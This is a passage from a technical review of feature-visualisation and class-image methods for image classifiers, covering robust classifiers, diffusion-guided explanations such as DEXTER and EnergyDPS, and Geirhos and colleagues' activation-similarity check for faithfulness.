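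Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average error L on the training images. Robust training minimises the error after the worst allowed change δ to each image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct class and ε limits the size of the change. In practice, a few steps of gradient ascent are used to find a harmful change for each image, and the network then learns to classify the changed image correctly. This discourages the network from relying on the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary networks.

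In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and robust ResNet-50 networks by maximising the activations of units in the last hidden layer, without any penalty, image transformations or generator. The ordinary network gave patterns that people couldn't interpret and that often still resembled the starting image. The robust network gave recognisable features, and each unit gave the same kind of feature whether the search started from noise or an unrelated photograph.

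They also compared the generated images with the test photographs that activated each unit most, and found the same features in both. This match is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a match produced by DGN-AM, whose generator learned from photographs. Their method used no such generator, so only the classifier could have supplied detailed knowledge of what the photographs contain.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, extended this to class images. For ImageNet, they started from a random blurry image and took 60 gradient steps towards the chosen class. They let the image move a distance of up to 40, whereas robust training used changes of at most 3. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, these distances are changes of about 10% and 0.8% of the pixel range. The classifier's gradients therefore remained useful far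 beyond the changes it had been trained to resist.

The generated images were diverse and fairly realistic, and the researchers showed randomly selected examples. Another classifier assigned them to their intended class even more confidently than it did images from BigGAN, but their overall statistics were further from those of real photographs. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the images are essentially adversarial examples, which often raise the confidence of other networks too.

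The blurry starting images still carried information about photographs, because each was drawn from a normal distribution fitted to shrunken photographs of the class. If most of the photographed lawn mowers stand on grass, the starting images for "lawn mower" will tend to be green where the grass usually appears. The classifier could then sharpen a green area into grass, even if it would not have produced grass from noise. Starting every class from the same noise, as Engstrom and colleagues did for some hidden units, would better test whether the context comes from the classifier.

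A failure in the same paper gives clearer evidence about context. The researchers trained a robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, then changed photographs of zebras to raise the "horse" score. With one version of robust training, the images didn't turn into plausible horses. The classifier appeared to associate horses with blue sky, so raising the score changed the background. The original photographs showed zebras and no generator was involved, so the blue probably came from the classifier.

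This result supports the lawn-mower argument. The researchers didn't report a test with edited skies, but their explanation is plausible. They say that when a task is too simple, a classifier can succeed by using the background and learn little about the animal. With two classes, a difference in typical skies may be enough to tell them apart. ImageNet's thousand classes should make such shortcuts less useful, though they would still help somewhat.

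Robust classifiers also partly answer Nguyen and colleagues' question about whether networks learn whole objects or only local details. A robust ResNet-50 can produce fairly coherent objects without a generator, so training on class labels can teach a network something about overall structure. This doesn't show that CaffeNet or an ordinary ResNet-50 learned the same thing.

Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a human prior on what a network learns. People aren't affected by tiny changes in pixels, and robust training pushes the network towards features with the same property. The preference for human-like features now comes from the training instead of the search for an image. A class image can then be faithful to the robust classifier, but we may learn little from it about an ordinary classifier that relies on patterns people can't see. Robust training can also greatly reduce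 accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues' robust ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate.

It is also unclear why robust classifiers give natural-looking images. *MAGIC* (2022) describes two possible explanations. Robust training may make the network learn more high-level features, or it may mainly keep the gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary. If the second explanation is right, a realistic image might reflect how the network responds to changes in its input more than what it has learned about the object.

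A classifier's robustness matters even when a generator helps produce the images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) guided a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier and then with a robust one, using the same class label and random seed. The robust classifier gave better images, which the researchers attribute to its more informative gradients. An ordinary classifier presumably leaves more of the image to the diffusion model. Fixing the seed is useful in any such comparison because it prevents chance differences in the starting noise from being mistaken for effects of the classifier.

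Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained coherent images from networks without robust training or a generator. They used CLIP, a family of networks that measure how well an image fits a text description, instead of a classifier with a fixed list of classes. Their method expresses the image as a sum of layers with different resolutions:

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

Each layer P_r is an image of r × r pixels, with r running from 1 to 224, and tanh keeps the pixel values in range. The search adjusts all the layers together for 100 steps. At each step, it averages the gradients over 32 copies of the image, each with random noise and a random shift of up to 56 pixels. The search can make a broad change in colour by adjusting only a few numbers in a coarse layer, so it is less likely to build the image out of fine noise.

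The researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Changing the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and an average over three CLIP networks produced some structure, but the images became coherent only with the layers of different resolutions. The finished images had roughly the same balance of low and high spatial frequencies as photographs. The layers, which act as a hand-made prior, probably contribute a lot to that aspect of the images' realism.

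The prior, however, contains no information about particular objects. When Fort and Whitaker asked for a volcanic eruption in Iceland, four separate runs gave plumes of smoke and suitable landscapes. The recognisable content must have come from CLIP, whose training had linked such scenes to words. But they gave CLIP extra prompts to suppress written text and, in some images, to improve the lighting, so the results don't show its response to a single description. Some CLIP networks also worked badly for no obvious reason, so poor images from this method are weak evidence that a network has learned little.

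Realistic visualisations made without a generator show that the classifier contains information about how objects look and that its gradients can guide a search towards images of them. They don't show that the classifier needs all that information to classify a photograph. For example, a search that maximises the mower score might produce a handle, wheels and lawn because all three raise the score, even if the classifier can recognise most real mowers from the wheels alone.

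A lawn-mower image made in this way from an ordinary classifier would nearly satisfy the third premise of the lawn-mower argument. Recognisable blades of grass would be hard to attribute to the prior. A plain green area would be weaker evidence, because one coarse layer can easily produce it, and the search may produce it instead of a cluttered garage just for that reason.

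## Class images made with text-to-image models

Text-to-image models can draw many more kinds of scene than the generator in DGN-AM. Most are diffusion models, which contain a network trained to predict the noise added to pictures. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that influence every denoising step.

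### Searching for a prompt

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, keep both the diffusion model and the classifier fixed and search for a prompt. If G(z, t) is the image that the model draws from starting noise z and prompt t, their method, DiffExplainer, minimises

average over z of −log P(c | G(z, t))

The gradient runs back from the class unit through the image and the denoising steps to the prompt. Each round uses fresh noise, because a prompt tuned to one noise pattern would no longer produce varied images. The result is a "soft" prompt, a list of numbers in the format the text encoder uses for words, though it need not match any actual word.

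Some of the images lack the object that the class is named after. For CaffeNet, the "bee" images show flowers, the "dog sled" images show dogs and snow, and the "flagpole" images show the US flag. For a robust ResNet-50, the "padlock" images show a wood pattern. DGN-AM's "bee" images do contain bees. Pennisi and colleagues argue that its generator can only reproduce the kinds of image it was trained on, and that this hides the classifier's biases.

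The flowers are evidence that flowers can be enough for a "bee" label, but not that the classifier ignores bees. −log P flattens out as P approaches one, so if flowers alone bring the probability close to one, the search gains almost nothing by adding a bee. DGN-AM's generator was also trained on ImageNet images of flowers, so its images may contain bees because bees excited the unit more, rather than because the generator couldn't leave them out. Pennisi and colleagues also report that their search sometimes gets stuck, depending on the random seed, so it may never have reached an image with a bee.

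The method was tested on a classifier with a planted bias. The classifier, a ResNet-50, was trained to estimate age from FairFaces, a collection of face photographs, after the data was altered so that each age range was paired with one ethnic group. The class images showed the planted link, but the only evidence is example pictures, without counts or a comparison classifier trained on unaltered data.

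A larger test used Salient ImageNet, in which people have labelled the five most important hidden features for each class as core (part of the object) or spurious. For 90 classes, the researchers generated images that activated both a feature and its class unit. They then used a segmentation program to measure how much of each image the named object filled, and labelled the feature spurious if the share was small. For living things, these labels matched the human ones more than 80% of the time in classes where all five features were core or all five were spurious. In mixed classes, agreement fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

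The researchers blame the labels, which people based on heatmaps and distorted images. Another possible explanation is that the search also rewarded the class unit, so the five images for a class may have reflected the class more than the individual features. That would cause few errors when all five features have the same label, but many when the labels differ.

### DEXTER

*DEXTER* replaces the soft prompt with real words, so that people can read what the search has found. It works as follows:

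1. Place a learnable vector in front of a sentence with up to six gaps, such as "a picture of a … with … and …".
2. Feed both to BERT, a fixed language model trained to fill in missing words, which gives every word in its vocabulary a probability for each gap.
3. Choose a word for each gap with the Gumbel-softmax, a random choice designed to let gradients through.
4. Translate the words into CLIP's vocabulary and have Stable Diffusion draw the image.
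5. Run the image through the classifier and compute the loss.
6. Pass the gradient all the way back, adjust only the learnable vector, and repeat.

For one class unit, the loss is

L = −log P(c | x) − Σ_i log s_i(y_i)

Here x is the image, s_i(w) is the probability BERT gives to word w in gap i, and y_i is the word with the best average so far in that gap, taken over all the rounds that used it. The first term rewards images that the classifier assigns to the class. The researchers added the second term because the gradient from the first was too weak by the time it reached the learnable vector.

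The second term raised the average share of images that a robust ResNet-50 assigned to the intended class from 11.8% to 75.4%. The test covered 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images generated from each final prompt.

Rewarding words that have already worked could keep the search stuck on an early guess. To test this, the researchers started some searches from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average was 76.8%, so a bad starting word did no lasting harm. They present this as a check for biases from BERT and Stable Diffusion, but it only tests the effect of the starting word. Stable Diffusion may still, for example, add a lawn whenever the prompt mentions a mower.

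### Testing the written reports

DEXTER also produces a written report on each class. It collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class, and ChatGPT-4o mini captions them. A second copy of ChatGPT-4o mini turns the captions into the report, which ends with a verdict on whether the class is biased.

The researchers tested the reports on two classifiers that separate people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. One learned from balanced data. The other learned from data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. There were four reports, one per classifier and age group:

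| Training data | Age group | Verdict | What the report mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 20–29 | May be biased | Skin tone, facial features, a "slight focus" on men |
| Biased | 50–59 | Biased | Youthful features, lighter skin, mostly women |
| Balanced | 20–29 | Not biased | Varied faces |
| Balanced | 50–59 | Not biased | Possible stereotypes about serious expressions |

All four verdicts fit the training data, which would happen about 6% of the time if each were a coin toss. But the reports on the biased classifier also list biases that nobody planted, and the report on young people only hints at the planted bias. Someone who didn't know about the gender imbalance might have looked for a problem with skin tone.

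A hundred online workers gave the reports average ratings between 3.88 and 4.20 out of 5. However, they knew from the questions whether the classifier had a gender bias, and they rated whether the report identified this accurately. Showing people only the reports and having them match each one to the classifier it describes would be a harder test.

The researchers also compared each report with one that the same pipeline generated from the training photographs. The similarity scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 indicates identical meaning. All the reports follow one template and discuss the same age groups, so they would be somewhat similar whatever the images showed. Comparing reports on the biased classifier with reports on the balanced photographs would show how much of the similarity comes from this shared format and subject.

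A better test of the words that DEXTER finds used Waterbirds, a dataset for studying spurious features in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. For a classifier trained on this dataset, DEXTER's words for "waterbird" were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", and its words for "landbird" were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard". The researchers used these words to sort the real training photographs by background, then trained a new classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training.

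The words therefore describe a real difference between the photographs that affects classifiers. This doesn't quite prove that this classifier responds to water by itself. Stable Diffusion may draw gulls when the prompt mentions the sea, and the gulls could have raised the score.

### Realism as evidence

Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned pictures, so it can draw a lion without help from the classifier. Suppose one classifier recognises the whole animal and another responds only to the texture of the mane. The prompt "lion" would produce the same realistic lion for both, and both would give it a high score. DEXTER doesn't receive the class name, but its search can find the name. In one run for "patio", the search moved from "house" through "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio".

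*DEXTER* contains a useful baseline for judging how much the search adds. The researchers simply asked Stable Diffusion for "a picture of a" followed by the class name, and counted how many of 100 images the robust ResNet-50 assigned to the class:

| Prompt | 15 classes with core features | 15 classes with spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4% | 43.1% |
| ChatGPT's description | 78.5% | 41.2% |
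| DEXTER | 87.9% | 63.0% |

In the core classes, a ten-minute search on powerful hardware improved on prompting with the class name alone by only 1.5 percentage points. Good images of these classes therefore provide almost no evidence about what the classifier learned. In the spurious classes, the search added about 20 points, so the differences between its images and those generated from the name alone are worth studying.

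A text-to-image model also makes it easier to compare class images with what the generator produces on its own, because we can name the class, such as mowers, in the prompt.

Automatic quality scores have the same weakness. The researchers used CLIP to judge whether images looked more like a "good photo" of the class than a "bad photo" of it. DEXTER scored 0.96 out of 1, and DGN-AM scored 0.57. But if a classifier labelled flowers as bees, a faithful image of flowers would probably score lower than an unfaithful image of a bee.

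To check the claims in the reports, the researchers added visual details from the reports to the plain prompts. The average share of images assigned to the intended class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. The share rose for 20 of the 30 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. For "rifle", adding details including "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the share from 85% to 68%.

Some of the gains may have occurred only because the longer prompt led Stable Diffusion to depict the class more accurately. The largest gain was for "miniskirt", where the added detail was "women wearing miniskirts". The classifier recognised none of the images generated from "A picture of a puck", but it recognised 79% when the prompt mentioned ice hockey, perhaps because Stable Diffusion then generated hockey pucks. For "space bar", adding grid layouts, framed artworks and black-and-white imagery raised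 the share from 6% to 57%. This result is more informative because framed artworks have little to do with keyboards. Adding the details to real photographs would test whether the classifier itself responds to them.

### Guidance from the classifier and checks on photographs

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) also uses the classifier's outputs to guide Stable Diffusion, but it adjusts the starting noise as well as the prompt's text codes, with separate codes for each denoising step. Its sampling method adds no further noise, so these inputs fully determine the image. To avoid images that merely fool the classifier, the search averages the gradient over 16 random crops with added noise.

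The search starts from "a photograph of a" and the class name, so the class is present from the beginning, as it is in UVCE, the same paper's editing method. In their most informative experiment, however, Augustin and colleagues looked for images on which two classifiers f and g disagree, by maximising

P_f(c | x) − P_g(c | x)

Both classifiers would recognise a perfect example of the class, so such an image can't show how they differ. The search has to move away from the ordinary picture, and the resulting changes to the image show something about the difference.

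They compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with one built from CLIP, which chooses the class whose name best fits the image. The search found four kinds of image that misled the CLIP classifier, and the researchers then looked for similar photographs in LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images:

| Image | CLIP classifier's label | Result with real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Waffle | Waffle iron | Partly confirmed: some waffles also misled the other classifier |
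| Stone arch bridge | Steel arch bridge | Many examples |
| Spoon on a wooden table | Wooden spoon | Many examples |
| A bar in space | Space bar | Few photographs fitted the pattern |

These photographs show that the errors aren't artefacts of the diffusion model. They don't show how common the errors are, because the researchers searched for pictures that fitted each pattern. For bridges, though, the researchers report that the CLIP classifier labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. When they replaced the ordinary classifier with another one, they found much the same errors, so the errors seem to come from the CLIP classifier.

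Augustin and colleagues also edited real photographs to raise or lower hidden features while keeping the main object almost unchanged. For "fiddler crab", raising a suspected spurious feature added sand and lowering it removed the sand, and the classifier's confidence changed greatly. In photographs of a fireboat and an alligator, raising a feature linked to "great white shark" changed the surface of the water. The classifier then classified both images as "great white shark", although the boat and alligator were still visible and no shark had appeared.

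This is strong evidence that the water affects the decision, since the classifier can't be responding to a shark drawn by the generator. But the edits may have introduced patterns too faint for people to see. Testing the classifier on photographs of empty water with the same kind of surface would be useful.

### What a prompt can't express

Zhou and colleagues argue that searching for a prompt restricts an explanation to the images that prompts can produce. Their ideal explanation is the tilted distribution q. Let m be its average score, and suppose a prompt gives a distribution r whose average score is at least m. Since log q = log p + βs − log Z,

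KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + β · (average of s under r) − log Z ≥ KL(r‖q) + KL(q‖p)

The prompt's images are therefore at least KL(r‖q) further from natural images than they need to be, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers call this the prompt information bottleneck. It disappears only if some prompt produces exactly q.

The inequality holds for any restricted set of distributions but doesn't show how large the loss is in practice. The loss should be smaller for soft prompts than for real words, because soft prompts are less constrained. It should be smaller still for DiG-IN, because it also adjusts the starting noise.

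An experiment on one hidden feature fits this ordering. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for DiffExplainer, MACO and dataset photographs. In a user study in *DEXTER*, people more often saw similarities of meaning or context between DEXTER's images and the highlighted parts of photographs. With DiffExplainer's images, they more often saw similarities of shape, colour or texture, which are harder to put into words.

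Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when a search has to match a text as well as excite a feature. They added a term that rewarded agreement with a description of a great white shark, as measured by CLIP, and produced four images:

| Feature's activation | Match with the shark description |
|---|---|
| 16.80 | 4.21 |
| 16.67 | 10.14 |
| 17.74 | 31.34 |
| 16.07 | 40.80 |

The match to the text rose almost tenfold while the activation stayed nearly constant, and the content of the images changed greatly. Matching a reference photograph instead of a text had a similar effect. So a high activation determines only part of an image's content, and any extra objective can determine the rest. DiffExplainer's option of starting the prompt with "a texture of" carries the same risk, because it may produce a texture whether or not the classifier relies on textures.

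The test covers one feature and one description. Zhou and colleagues also accept that a text objective is appropriate for questions about a particular label, such as which features wrongly trigger a class.

### EnergyDPS

To avoid prompts, Zhou and colleagues propose EnergyDPS, which guides an unprompted diffusion model directly with the activation of the feature. The steps are:

1. Start from an image of pure noise.
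2. Use the diffusion model to predict what the finished image will look like.
3. Take an ordinary denoising step, including a little fresh noise.
4. Run the predicted image through the network under study and read off the feature's activation.
5. Compute how each value in the current noisy image affects that activation, and move the image in the direction that raises it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the noise is gone.

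With x′ for the result of the ordinary step, x̂₀ for the predicted finished image and ζ for a step size, the fifth step is

x ← x′ + ζβ · ∂s(x̂₀)/∂x

The program switches the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a set limit, so that extreme values don't dominate. Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this procedure draws samples from q. The ideal correction is unknown in general, so EnergyDPS uses the gradient at the predicted image instead, and its samples only approximate q.

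Sampling images at different activation levels can reveal content that a search for the highest activation would miss. For one feature, images with low activations showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court. As the activation rose, a tennis ball became the main content and the surroundings varied more.

The main comparison used 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, an image network trained without class labels. A second network extracted these features, which are directions in a hidden layer rather than class units. The researchers tuned each method to reach a similar activation, then applied two automatic measures of image quality, QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people and two AI models also viewed four images per feature without being told which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4.

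| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The column for people averages the scores of all four raters. The paper's headline averages of 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92 match only the first three raters in its detailed results, but including the fourth doesn't change which method comes first. Individual ratings differed widely. One person gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. Descriptions of EnergyDPS images were also slightly more consistent with each other than descriptions of the other methods' images.

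EnergyDPS clearly produces images with a more obvious common theme, but none of these measures tests faithfulness. A generator that produced four sharp photographs of cats for every feature would receive excellent ratings, and everyone would describe its images in the same way. The similar activations rule out a failure that extreme, but very different images can activate a feature equally, as the shark images show.

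Another result in the paper shows the problem with quality scores. The researchers replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on faces, which should be poor at explaining most features. Its NRQM score was 6.74, almost the same as before, and its QualiCLIP score of 0.479 was still better than those of MACO and DiffExplainer.

The comparison also changes the diffusion model along with the prompts. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, while EnergyDPS used a model trained on ImageNet, the dataset the features came from. Using the same diffusion model for both methods would better show how much harm the prompts do.

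Zhou and colleagues concede that prompts lose less when the target is a class output, because a prompt can usually express what a class label names. Their results are therefore a weak argument against using DiffExplainer or DEXTER for class images, although a class unit may also respond to patterns that are hard to describe in a prompt. EnergyDPS could be guided by the logit instead, but its diffusion model was also trained on photographs.

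## Comparing activations inside the network

Two images can raise a class's logit by the same amount while activating quite different units in earlier layers. If a generated image of a class explains how the classifier recognises photographs of that class, it should activate roughly the same units as the photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues turned this idea into a numerical check, and the generated images they tested mostly failed it.

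### A unit with two routes

The check grew out of the GoogLeNet that the same researchers had altered to display the wrong class images. They gave its "feather" unit a small circuit with three inputs. F is the activation of the original feather unit, and D is the activation of a doughnut unit. E comes from the small network that separates photographs (E = 1) from images made by the search (E = 0). The circuit computes

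B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a constant larger than D and F ever get, and A is the new output for "feather". Take k = 100 and a photograph of a feather with F = 15 and D = 2. Then B = 0, C = 15 and A = 15, so the unit behaves as before. For a synthetic image, E = 0, so C = 0 and A = D. Gradient ascent on A therefore raises the doughnut unit's activation and draws a doughnut.

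The activations of B and C show which route an image took, but the value of A doesn't. Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether class images also take a different route in an unaltered network.

### How the check works

Photographs of cats should activate some of the same units, because they share features such as paws. Even unrelated photographs will activate some of them, since both a cat and an aeroplane can appear against a blue sky. The check therefore compares a class image with two baselines.

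For each layer, it uses Spearman's rank correlation. This replaces every activation with its rank within the layer and then correlates the two lists of ranks. The result is 1 if the two images put the activations in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Three averages are needed:

- S_same, for pairs of photographs of the same class
- S_diff, for pairs of photographs of different classes
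- S_gen, for class images paired with photographs of their class

The rescaled similarity is then

(S_gen − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

The score is 1 when a class image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 when it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are. For example, if S_same is 0.40, S_diff is 0.10 and S_gen is 0.13 in one layer, the rescaled similarity is 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.1, so the class image is barely more similar to photographs of its class than a photograph of another class is.

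Rank correlation suits the comparison of activations because generated images of a class usually produce much larger activations than photographs do. A uniform increase doesn't affect the correlation, and a few extreme values can't dominate it.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to GoogLeNet, which they call Inception-V1, using class images from the 2017 Fourier search. They studied class units because it is clear what each one should respond to, which isn't true of hidden units. They chose ten classes at random, made ten class images for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

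Comparing every pair of validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years. The network has 138 layers and sublayers. The largest produces 802,816 activations, and computing one rank correlation over them takes about a third of a second. Even for the ten classes, the researchers computed only every tenth same-class pair, every hundredth different-class pair and every fifth pair of a class image and a photograph. They dropped a few layers in which the two baselines were less than 0.01 apart, because the score divides by that gap. They also smoothed the results over seven neighbouring layers.

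The rescaled similarity stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, photographs of a class were about as similar to their own class images as to photographs of something else. The researchers got the same pattern with Pearson correlation, which uses the activations themselves instead of their ranks, and with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists.

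The rise in similarity in the late layers is weak evidence that the network comes to process generated and real images in the same way. The search that generates the images increases the class unit's activation, and correctly classified photographs also activate that unit more than any other class unit, so some agreement near the output is almost guaranteed.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This is a broad claim to base on 100 images from one network, although the gap is large. The result also matters less to someone who only wants to know what activates a unit most strongly.

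### Are the class images just unusual?

Class images look nothing like the photographs the network learned from, so perhaps any unusual image would fail the check. After a reviewer raised this possibility, Geirhos and colleagues tested it by recalculating the two baselines with photographs from two other collections, ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but different photographs, and standard classifiers are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only things that belong to no ImageNet class.

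Two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing produced much more similar activations than a class image and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers. If unusual content were enough to make activations dissimilar, the NINCO pairs should have had little in common. The results for ImageNet-V2 were similar. The researchers conclude that either unusualness plays no role or class images are even further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

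The control is limited because both photographs in each pair came from the same collection. They often shared the same unusual features, so they could still match. The control also doesn't test strange pictures of familiar things, which is what class images are, because NINCO contains ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things. Comparing paintings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer test.

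If the generated images of a class are so strange that the network handles them differently from photographs, that would explain the failure, but the images still wouldn't show how the network handles photographs.

A smaller part of the gap may come simply from the images being synthetic, however realistic they look. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) paired 793 photographs of scenes with Stable Diffusion images of the same content. They made one set from prompts listing the labelled objects in each photograph, and another by slightly altering the photographs. They then compared the activations of 64 units in the last hidden layer of InceptionV3, a later relative of GoogLeNet.

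They had already linked some of these units to concepts such as "desk". When a unit's concept matched an object in the photograph, the photograph activated the unit more strongly than the synthetic image did in 66% of comparisons with prompted images and 74% of comparisons with altered photographs. The 74% figure is more informative because a prompted image might not contain the object.

The shares were 96% and 92% for units that had responded strongly to the photograph, but these figures are probably inflated. A unit picked for its unusually strong response to one image will tend to respond less to almost any other, including a second photograph of the same room. Comparing two real photographs would have been a useful control.

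These differences are mostly in the strength of the response, and a uniform weakening doesn't change the rank correlation. Even so, a good class image might score somewhat below 1 because a generator made it. We could estimate the size of this effect by running the check on images of cats generated without the classifier.

### Early layers

A class image with odd colours could differ from photographs in the early layers and still show the right object, as a pencil drawing does. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such differences are harmless, but reply that the mismatch continues into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to object parts and complex concepts. A class image that shows what matters about a cat should at least resemble cat photographs in those layers.

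This seems right for the middle of the network. It also means a single average over all layers would be misleading, because it would mix harmless differences with serious ones.

### Differences in position

A more serious problem is that the check compares activations position by position. The 802,816 activations in GoogLeNet's largest layer are divided into 64 channels, each covering a 112 × 112 grid of positions. If a cat's ears are on the left in one image and on the right in another, the same channel will respond in different places.

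Suppose a channel that detects ears has only four positions. The activations in this table are invented:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Class image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The channel detects the same amount of ear in both images, with an average activation of 2.75 in each. But the activations' ranks are exactly reversed, so the rank correlation is −1.

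The rescaling removes some of this effect, because two photographs of cats can also have ears in different places. But photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, with sky above and ground below, so photographs of a class gain some similarity from their composition. Images from the Fourier search probably gain less, because they often repeat a pattern across the whole frame. The agreement between the three measures doesn't rule this out, since all of them compare the same positions.

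The grids also shrink with depth, to 7 × 7 near the end of GoogLeNet. Position matters less in a smaller grid, which might explain part of the rise in the last third.

A simple remedy would be to average each channel over all its positions, for both photographs and class images, before computing the correlation. If the score stayed near 0, position couldn't be the explanation. But an image of a dog cut into pieces and rearranged could also score well after averaging, so it makes sense to report the score with and without averaging.

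### Other methods and newer networks

Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results, and recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method run the check. *Feature Accentuation*, a later paper, repeated the comparison using the Pearson correlation, and ordinary visualisations again did badly.

Görgün and colleagues didn't run the check in their main experiments with VITAL, but they compared activations in the last hidden layer for five breeds of dog. They used t-SNE, which places images with similar activations close together on a flat map. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Images from the Fourier search all landed in one spot, away from every photograph, and VITAL's images landed in the middle of the clusters for their breeds.

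The position of the Fourier images suggests that their problems persist almost to the output. But t-SNE shows which images are neighbours better than it shows how far apart they are, so the map can't be converted into a score. Images from DeepInversion, another method that uses activation statistics, also landed in the right clusters, although it was hard to recognise a dog in them.

For newer networks, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines a "plausibility score", which measures how far a generated image of a class is from photographs of that class in the network's intermediate layers. The paper compares MACO, the Fourier search and a search on pixels, using two vision transformers and a convolutional network. Such a distance can rank methods, but we need the same two baselines as in the original check to tell whether even the best method's images are close enough to the photographs.

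Heatmaps, which mark the parts of a photograph that affect a classifier's output, raise a related worry. Some methods find these parts by optimisation, and the search may raise the score through pathways in the network that the photograph did not activate. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) calls this "pathway rerouting" and tested how often such a search could produce the target class from a completely black input. Without constraints, the search succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases across six networks, including GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. With one of the constraints tested, it succeeded in at most 0.1%.

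A black image contains no evidence for any class, so these searches must have created it. This makes it likely that unconstrained searches for class images also find unusual routes in newer networks. It is weaker evidence about searches with a strong prior. How DGN-AM or the diffusion-based methods would do on the original check is still unknown.

### Passing the check without being faithful

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient, and compare it to an X-ray. A fracture on the X-ray shows that something is wrong, but a clear X-ray doesn't mean a blood test would be normal.

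Their example is the grass unit whose visualisation shows cows on grass. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, that visualisation would pass the test, because it activates the network's grass and cow detectors just as the photographs do. We could not tell from the result that the unit does not respond to the cow.

To see why, suppose this is the class unit for "cow", and that its logit equals the activation of a grass channel. A second channel detects the shape of a cow but has no effect on the logit. The numbers are again invented:

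| Image | Grass channel | Cow-shape channel | "Cow" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cow on grass | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Class image of a cow on grass | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Class image of grass alone | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The class image with the cow matches the photograph perfectly and the one with only grass doesn't, so the check favours the first, even though the second is the faithful one. Calling similarity "necessary" may therefore be too strong, because an image can lose similarity by leaving out something the class unit ignores.

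The check has this problem because it gives every activation the same weight. Görgün and colleagues make a similar point about a unit that detects a bird's beak. Grass has nothing to do with beaks, but it may excite the same channels in many photographs of birds. This is one reason VITAL uses relevance weights.

We could add the same weights to the check. For the "cow" unit, the cow-shape channel would have zero weight, so the image of grass alone would also match the photograph. That would remove the unfair penalty, but the image with the cow would still pass.

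Some images can be expected to pass this check regardless of what the classifier has learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that top-activating photographs would pass simply because they are photographs. A generator that has learned to put cows on grass has an advantage for much the same reason as one that draws mowers on lawns. Methods such as VITAL that optimise for matching activations will also tend to do well, because the check measures what they already optimise.

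As with comparisons by eye, a match between the activations for generated and real images is most informative when the visualisation method uses a weak prior. If the prior is strong, only a mismatch would be very informative.

### Matching activations in unrecognisable images

In the opposite case, an image produces almost the same activations as a photograph, but people can't tell what it shows. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made such images deliberately in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. A model metamer is an image whose activations in a network nearly match those of a particular photograph, at least from some layer onwards.

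The researchers made model metamers as follows:

1. Choose a photograph and a layer, and record the photograph's activations in that layer.
2. Start from random noise.
3. Change the pixels by gradient descent to reduce the distance between the noise image's activations and the recorded ones.
4. Keep the result only if the activations match far better than those of random pairs of images do, and the network assigns both images to the same class.

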